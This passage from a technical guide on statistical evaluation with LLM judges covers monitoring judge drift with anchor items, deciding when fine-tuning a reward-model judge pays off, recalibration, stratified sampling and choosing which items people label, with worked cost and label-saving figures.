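| 0.2 | 96% | 105% |
| 0 | 100% | 125% |

Under these assumptions, the old λ makes the estimate less precise than human labels alone once the correlation has fallen below half its old value. The estimate is still unbiased, because the old λ doesn't depend on the new labels. With only about 20 labels, keeping the old λ may be better if the correlation has barely changed, since estimating a new one adds roughly 6% to the variance.

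Reusing a correction from an old model pair biases the estimate if the judge's error is different on the new pair. Suppose the judge's average was 0.58 on the old pair and the human average was 0.54, so the evaluator subtracts 0.04 from the judge's average on every later pair. On a new pair, the judge's average is 0.62 and the true win rate is 0.52. The corrected estimate is 0.58, which is 6 points too high because the judge overrates the new model by 10 points instead of 4. Labelling more items with the judge or collecting more human labels on the old pair doesn't remove this bias.

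A similar bias arises if the judge changes partway through an evaluation, so that one version labels the k correction items and another labels the pool. The two versions' biases then don't cancel. Running a single version on every item prevents this. That is easy with a fine-tuned judge whose weights the evaluator has stored, but a provider can change a judge behind an API without notice.

### Monitoring the correlation

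The correction labels for a new pair can also be used to check whether ρ has fallen, so basic monitoring needs no extra human labels. With 200 labels, the standard error of ρ is about 0.06, which is small enough to detect a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 but not to reliably detect a fall to 0.4. Averaging over five opponents, with 200 labels each, reduces the standard error to less than 0.03.

The evaluator should also compute ρ for the untuned judge on the same labels. If ρ has fallen for both judges, the new items are probably harder to predict, as the strong models' answers were for Singh and colleagues' untrained models. If ρ has fallen only for the fine-tuned judge, its training data is probably out of date.

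The judge's own probabilities can give a warning of poor accuracy before any labels arrive. Huang and colleagues measured a fine-tuned judge's confidence by comparing its uncertainty about its output with its base model's. JudgeLM was 79.8% accurate on the half of PandaLM's test set where this measure showed the most confidence, compared with 67.5% on a random half. If the judge has low confidence on many of a new model's responses, it is worth checking ρ early.

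Detecting a change in the judge itself requires items that stay the same. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied companies that use a language model to score their product continuously. When the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has changed. Li's method has the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors, at regular intervals. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors, so if the average gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge must have changed.

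The test works like a series of bets that starts with a stake of 1. Each re-scored anchor is a bet that the gap has moved from its original average. If nothing has changed, the bets gain nothing on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Five rating scales and two directions make ten such series, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

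Li tried this on ratings of assistant responses and of summaries, with 60 simulated runs for each. The runs used a real change, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. With 200 anchors and one re-scored after every five ordinary items, the test detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant responses and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new observation, raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

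A second test monitors the product's scores. If both tests raise an alarm, the method identifies the judge as the cause unless the anchor alarm comes much later. When Li gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt and allowed a delay of up to 300 items, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on assistant responses and in all 120 on summaries.

Anchors can't show that a fine-tuned judge is out of date, because its outputs on them stay the same as long as its weights and prompt do, even if ρ on new models has dropped to zero. Li's test also tracks the average gap, while the saving in human labels depends on the correlation, so an evaluator should compute ρ on the anchors as well. The anchors must stay out of the judge's training data.

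Together, the checks can separate the main causes of a fall in ρ:

| Result of the checks | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's outputs on the anchors have changed | A new judge version, prompt or software setting | Restore the old version, or run the new one on every item |
| The outputs are the same, but the current annotators' labels on the anchors fit them worse than the old labels did | Different annotators or instructions | Retrain on labels from the current annotators |
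| The anchors show no change, and both the fine-tuned and the untuned judge do worse on the new pair | Items that are harder to predict | Keep the judge and plan for more human labels |
| The anchors show no change, and only the fine-tuned judge does worse | Outdated training data | Retrain on newer responses |

### When to retrain

The release of a new base model is not enough reason to replace the judge. In 18 tests, Yang and colleagues compared a judge with the next larger or newer one in its family on the same items. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that only two upgrades were reliably better, both from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 4-billion one. An evaluator can make a similar paired comparison by computing ρ² for the old and new judges on the same labels, and should also check how each judge handles ties and unreadable outputs. In one of Yang and colleagues'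 experiments, the software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for the first response, which would look like position bias.

Once an evaluator has reported a model's win rate, the human labels used to correct it are a convenient source of newer data for training the judge that will evaluate the next model. This doesn't reduce the labels available for the next correction, which uses new labels on new responses. However, the evaluator must not use the retrained judge to recalculate the old win rate from the same labels.

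Singh and colleagues' results suggest that retraining from the original base model works better than briefly updating the old judge. They didn't test training on a mixture of old and new responses, which would be the natural choice when there are only a few hundred new labels.

Evaluators can also weight the old comparisons by how closely their responses resemble the new model's. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* weights each training example by how likely the current model is to produce its responses, relative to the model that wrote them. Retraining the reward model with these weights at intervals, instead of after every update, was enough to improve results on summarisation and chat. The method requires the probabilities that the original model gave to its responses, which evaluators usually can't get for the commercial models in public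 vote collections.

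## Deciding whether to fine-tune

Suppose an evaluator would need 1,000 human labels without a judge and has a pool of 10,000 pairs. On a very large pool, the untuned Skywork-8B saves 8.3% of the labels and the fine-tuned version saves 24.8%. On this pool, the evaluator needs about 925 labels with the untuned judge and about 771 with the fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning saves about 154 labels for each model pair whose win rate is estimated. If the fine-tuned judge's ρ² falls to 15% on a new model, the evaluator needs 863 labels and fine-tuning saves only 62.

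Zhou and colleagues suggest considering, before fine-tuning, how many human labels the judge saves without it and how many models the evaluator will test in future. Their average savings may not hold for other prompts and annotators, so it is worth measuring the saving on a small pilot first.

### Running a pilot

1. Draw 100 to 400 pairs at random from the pool and have people label them.
2. Run several off-the-shelf judges on these pairs, including at least one reward model and one prompted model.
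3. Compute ρ² for each judge, counting ties as 0.5, with a confidence interval.
4. If old votes are available, fine-tune one or two reward models on them with published settings, and compute their ρ² on the same pilot labels.
5. Convert each ρ² into the number of labels needed, and compare the labels saved with the cost of training.

The pilot doesn't add to the number of human labels needed, because the evaluator can count its labels among the correction labels. Using them to choose between a few judges makes the final interval only slightly too narrow.

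The examples to label must be drawn at random, however. In a test on image classifiers, Boyeau and colleagues favoured one category when choosing which images to label. Their 90% intervals contained the true accuracy 50% of the time with 50 labels and 16% with 500, because more labels narrowed the interval around the wrong value. When they weighted the images to correct for the preference, the intervals again contained the true accuracy more than 90% of the time.

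Fisher's transformation is a standard way to calculate the interval around ρ². It converts ρ to ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3) for n pilot labels, converts both ends back and squares them. This works when both ends are positive. The last column uses the pool of 10,000.

| Measured saving | Pilot labels | 95% interval for the saving | Labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
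| 8.3% | 100 | 1% to 21% | 807 to 991 |
| 8.3% | 400 | 4% to 14% | 871 to 965 |
| 24.8% | 100 | 11% to 40% | 625 to 898 |
| 24.8% | 400 | 18% to 32% | 700 to 838 |

With 100 labels, the evaluator can't tell a nearly useless judge from one that saves a fifth of the labels, although Zhou and colleagues write that a small labelled subset is enough to predict the saving accurately. The transformation used to compute the interval also assumes normally distributed data, so for preference labels it is safer to check the interval by recomputing ρ² on many random resamples of the pilot items.

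The difference between two judges on the same items is easier to measure. If the tuned and untuned judges' outputs have a correlation of 0.6, the interval for the 16.5-point gain is about 4 to 29 points with 100 labels and 10 to 23 with 400. A pilot with 100 labels can show that fine-tuning helped, but not whether it helped enough to be worthwhile.

The pilot also reveals practical faults. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 didn't always follow the required output format, and some model pairs had too few valid verdicts to compute a saving in human labels.

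### How many comparisons repay the training

If the training votes are free, fine-tuning pays for itself after

cost of training / (labels saved per comparison × price per label)

comparisons. Zhou and colleagues used four H100 GPUs to fine-tune Skywork-8B but give no running time, so the cost here is an estimate. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). With 30,000 comparisons, two responses in each, and 500 tokens per response including the prompt, one pass covers 30 million tokens. For 8 billion parameters, that is about an hour's work for one H100 at 40% of its top speed.

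Assuming a run takes four GPU-hours, including overheads, at $3 per GPU-hour, it costs $12. Zhou and colleagues tried 18 combinations of settings, so the same search plus a final run would cost $228. Three days of an engineer's time, at an assumed $800 a day, bring the total to $2,628.

Label prices vary more. Chaganty and colleagues paid about $0.15 per rating in their 2018 study. The other two prices in the table, $1 for a careful annotator and $20 for an expert, are assumptions.

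| Situation | Labels saved per comparison | Comparisons at $0.15 | At $1 | At $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the untuned Skywork-8B | 154 | 114 | 18 | 1 |
| Against the best off-the-shelf judge | 118 | 149 | 23 | 2 |
| Against the untuned Skywork-8B, if ρ² falls to 15% | 62 | 283 | 43 | 3 |
| Against the best off-the-shelf judge, if ρ² falls to 15% | 26 | 674 | 102 | 6 |

Fine-tuning should be compared with the best judge available without training. On Chatbot Arena, ArmoRM-8B and GPT-4 each saved 12.2% of the human labels off the shelf, leaving 889 to collect. Against that baseline, fine-tuning Skywork-8B saves 118 labels instead of 154. A developer who plans 40 comparisons at $1 a label would gain about $2,100 if the judge's correlation holds, and lose about $1,600 if its ρ² falls to 15%.

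Most of the cost is the engineer's time and the search for settings. Someone with a working training script can try the published settings for $12, and saving 118 labels in one comparison covers that cost even at $0.15 per label. It therefore makes sense to try one run with those settings first, test the judge on the pilot labels, and pay for a search only if the gain looks promising. Retraining on newer responses costs about as much as this single run.

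If the evaluator has to buy the training labels, fine-tuning saves money only over enough comparisons. Buying 30,000 labels to save 154 per comparison takes 195 comparisons to break even, whatever the price of a label. On MT-Bench, fine-tuning on about 2,200 labels raised Skywork-8B's saving from 7.5% to 12.6%. That saves 47 more labels per comparison, so breaking even would also take 47 comparisons.

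### The cost of the pool

These figures assume the pool of items already exists, but every extra item requires a response from each model. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists September 2026 prices for four models that offered good quality for their cost, from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens. With 500-token responses, comparing the $40 model with the $3 one costs about 2.2 cents per item, or $194 for 9,000 extra items. At $0.15 a label, the fine-tuned judge's full saving of 229 labels is worth only $34.

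Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive how much of the pool people should label for the most precise estimate on a fixed budget. Let g be the cost of adding one item to the pool and h the price of a human label. For a judge whose outputs have been rescaled so that the best λ is 1, their result becomes

share of the pool to label = √[(g/h) × (1 − ρ²)/ρ²]

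If the formula gives 1 or more, people should label every item and the judge is of no use. Extra items are worth buying only if g is less than ρ²/(1 − ρ²) times h. This limit is 9% of the label price for the untuned Skywork-8B and 33% for the fine-tuned one. When an item costs 2.2 cents, labels must cost more than about 24 cents for the untuned judge to be useful, or about 7 cents for the fine-tuned one.

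Under the formula, if a label costs $1, people should label 49% of the pool when the judge is untuned and 26% when it is fine-tuned. If a label costs $20, the shares fall to 11% and 6%. The pool of 10,000, of which people label 7.7% when the judge is fine-tuned, therefore suits expensive labels or cheap models. When labels are cheap and models are expensive, a smaller pool is better, but both judges then save fewer labels than the break-even table shows.

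### Using a newer prompted model instead

A stronger prompted model might make fine-tuning unnecessary. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 on recent Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. For each pair they report how often the judge was right when people preferred Claude and when they preferred its opponent. Together with the win rate, these two rates determine ρ²:

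| Claude Opus 4's opponent | Human labels behind the rates | ρ² for GPT-4o mini | ρ² for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 49 | 18% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 41 | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | About 49 | 2% | 2% |

The averages are 10% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for GPT-5.2, no better than the 12.2% that GPT-4 achieved on older models. Each value is very uncertain because there are so few labels. For example, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's 22% runs from about 3% to 46%.

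Chen and colleagues also repeated the evaluation 1,000 times with different random labels, and the 90% intervals from PPI++ averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 human labels alone would give a width of about 0.24 to 0.26, so this test shows no sign that PPI++ saves labels either.

Boyeau and colleagues found a larger benefit. They used 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 20 models, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, to estimate each model's Bradley–Terry strength. The judge increased the effective sample size by 20% to 25%, which saves 17% to 20% of the human labels. Across several judges, the increase was 20% to 35%, which saves 17% to 26%.

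These savings apply to a whole ranking, so they may not hold for the win rate between a single pair of models. Judges that merely recognise strong models probably don't inflate the savings, because the fitted strengths already account for most of the difference in strength between models.

GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may do better. But human disagreement puts the same ceiling on their performance, and their only information about a particular group of annotators is what the prompt contains. Hard verdicts may also have limited both judges' performance in Chen and colleagues' test. An evaluator should therefore include a current model in the pilot, with graded outputs if possible, before paying for training.

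A prompted judge also has a running cost. At 1,500 tokens per pair, labelling 10,000 pairs costs $45 with a model priced at $3 per million tokens and $600 with one priced at $40. A reward model with 8 billion parameters can label the same pairs on one GPU for a few dollars.

### Recalibrating the judge's outputs

Recalibration leaves the judge unchanged and learns a curve that predicts the average human label from the judge's output. Because the curve has only one input, recalibration needs far fewer labels than fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues use cross-fitting to learn the curve.

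In the 2026 version of their paper, they compared recalibration with PPI++ on three tasks. Recalibration reduced the number of labels needed by about 4% to 6% for chest X-rays, by 5% to 6% for the toxicity of online comments, and by 18% to 22% for wine ratings. In the wine task, GPT-5.4 nano had placed each review in one of five categories from "very bad" to "very good". To reach one target precision on that task, they needed 2,744 ratings with human labels alone, 2,625 with PPI++ and 2,163 with recalibration.

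Recalibration is most useful in cases like the wine reviews, where most fell into the top two categories and the steps between categories didn't correspond to equal steps in the critics' ratings. A single λ can't correct for these unequal steps.

A preference judge is likely to gain less from recalibration. If it outputs only 1 or 0, recalibration adds nothing once λ is tuned. A reward model trained with log-likelihood should already output something close to the expected human label. Ji and colleagues also estimated regression coefficients, and their recalibration curves could use other information, such as a patient's age, which may explain part of their gain. Even a small gain isn't guaranteed. On the X-ray task, at the least demanding precision, recalibration needed 4,315 labels, while using human labels alone needed 3,955.

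### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling divides the pool into groups before anyone labels it. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, grouped items by the judge's own output:

1. Run the judge on the pool and sort the items into ten equal groups, from the lowest outputs to the highest.
2. Decide how many items people will label in each group, and draw them at random within the group.
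3. Compute a control-variate estimate for each group, with its own λ.
4. Average the estimates, weighting each group by its share of the pool.

The simplest choice in step 2 is to label the same share of every group. The best choice is to make each group's number of labels proportional to its share of the pool times the standard deviation of z − λẑ within the group, so that people label more items where the judge is less reliable. Fisch and colleagues estimate this standard deviation from the judge's own probabilities. If those probabilities are wrong, the final estimate is somewhat less precise, but its intervals remain valid.

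They report how much narrower the intervals were than with human labels alone. The table gives the largest improvements and converts them into savings.

| Task | PPI++: narrower by | Saving | Stratified: narrower by | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether summaries match their source | 10% | 19% | 20% | 36% |
| Whether answers have support in a document | 20% | 36% | 30% | 51% |
| Share of spiral galaxies | 25% | 44% | 35% | 58% |

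Fisch and colleagues also write that 300 labels were as useful as about 600 for the summaries. This doesn't fit the 20% figure, which would make 300 labels as useful as about 470.

None of these tasks involves estimating a win rate. Stratification also helps only if the groups differ. In Fisch and colleagues' simulations, it gave no benefit when the judge was equally biased and equally noisy in both groups. It helped a great deal when the bias differed, where PPI++ was barely better than human labels alone. Grouping preference labels by prompt type may therefore help, since Zhu, Tan and colleagues found that a reward model's overrating was much larger on factual questions than on mathematics.

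With 100 labels split across ten groups, each group has about ten, and estimating a separate λ from ten labels helps only if the correlation within the group exceeds about 0.35, which is unlikely when the judge's outputs within a group are nearly the same. Using a single λ for all groups avoids this problem. Fisch and colleagues prove that, in large samples with proportional allocation, a single λ gives a variance no higher than that of PPI++.

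### Choosing which items people label

Angelopoulos and colleagues take the same idea down to single items. Each item x has its own probability π(x) of receiving a human label, proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it and capped at 1. The estimate is the average over the pool of

ẑ + (z − ẑ)/π(x) for items with a human label, and ẑ for all others.

An item with a 10% chance of being labelled counts ten times when people do label it, and this keeps the estimate unbiased.

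The gain from choosing which items people label depends on how much the judge's reliability varies between items. In the earlier example, 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of people prefer the first response on the four kinds of item, and the judge outputs these shares. Its expected squared error is 0.09 on the clear items and 0.24 on the close ones, so people should label the close ones 1.6 times as often. This lowers the variance by only 5.5% compared with labelling at random.

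Preference data limit the gain because people disagree on most items, and that disagreement causes much of the judge's error. For a balanced pair and a well-calibrated judge, the extra reduction cannot exceed ρ². To reach that limit, the judge would have to predict the label correctly with full confidence on some items and do no better than chance on the rest.

Estimating the judge's errors is also harder in practice than in theory. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that there may be too few human labels to tell where the judge is unreliable, which they call a "cold start". They also warn that existing judges give poor uncertainty estimates. Collecting some human labels in a pilot helps with the first problem.

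Someone who ranks many models can also choose which *pairs of models* people compare. Sargent and colleagues simulated a leaderboard of ten models with 10,000 votes and counted how often the data identified the best model with confidence. The rate was 38% when they chose pairs at random, and 52% when 90% of the votes went to pairs involving a model that might still be the best. Adding judge labels on 30,000 other prompts raised it to 74%.

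In a separate test where most votes went to the leading models, the judge reduced the average squared error of the estimated strengths by 36%. A reward model supplied the votes in both tests, and a judge may predict its votes more easily than those of real people.

Targeted voting requires an estimator that weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair was chosen. Otherwise, the most frequently compared pairs will distort the ranking. When Sargent and colleagues applied ordinary PPI++ to votes collected mainly on the leading models, the nominal 90% intervals for at least one pair of models almost never contained the true value. With the weights, coverage was at least 88% for every pair.

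### Combining these methods with fine-tuning

All of these methods work with a fine-tuned judge, and some benefit from one. The judges in Fisch and colleagues' two text tasks were fine-tuned models, and stratification still made the intervals narrower. In another simulation, Sargent and colleagues used judge labels to compare expensive models less often without losing precision. Costs fell by 53% when the judge output the true preference probabilities, 14% when its outputs had a correlation of 0.71 with them, and 2% when the correlation was 0.32.

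Recalibrating the judge and stratifying by its output largely correct the same fault, so an evaluator who has done one can expect little further gain from the other, apart from the benefit of labelling more items in the less reliable groups. Within a narrow group, the judge's outputs are almost equal, so the remaining variation is that of the human labels around the group's average. Recalibration leaves the same variation.

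A prompted judge can add to the savings from a fine-tuned one if the evaluator regresses the human labels on both judges' outputs. Suppose the fine-tuned judge alone saves 24.8% of the labels, the prompted judge alone saves 12.2%, and their outputs have a correlation of 0.4. Together they save 27.5%, which reduces the labels needed from 771 with the fine-tuned judge alone to 746. If the prompted judge's verdicts cost $45, adding them saves money only if each label costs more than $1.80.
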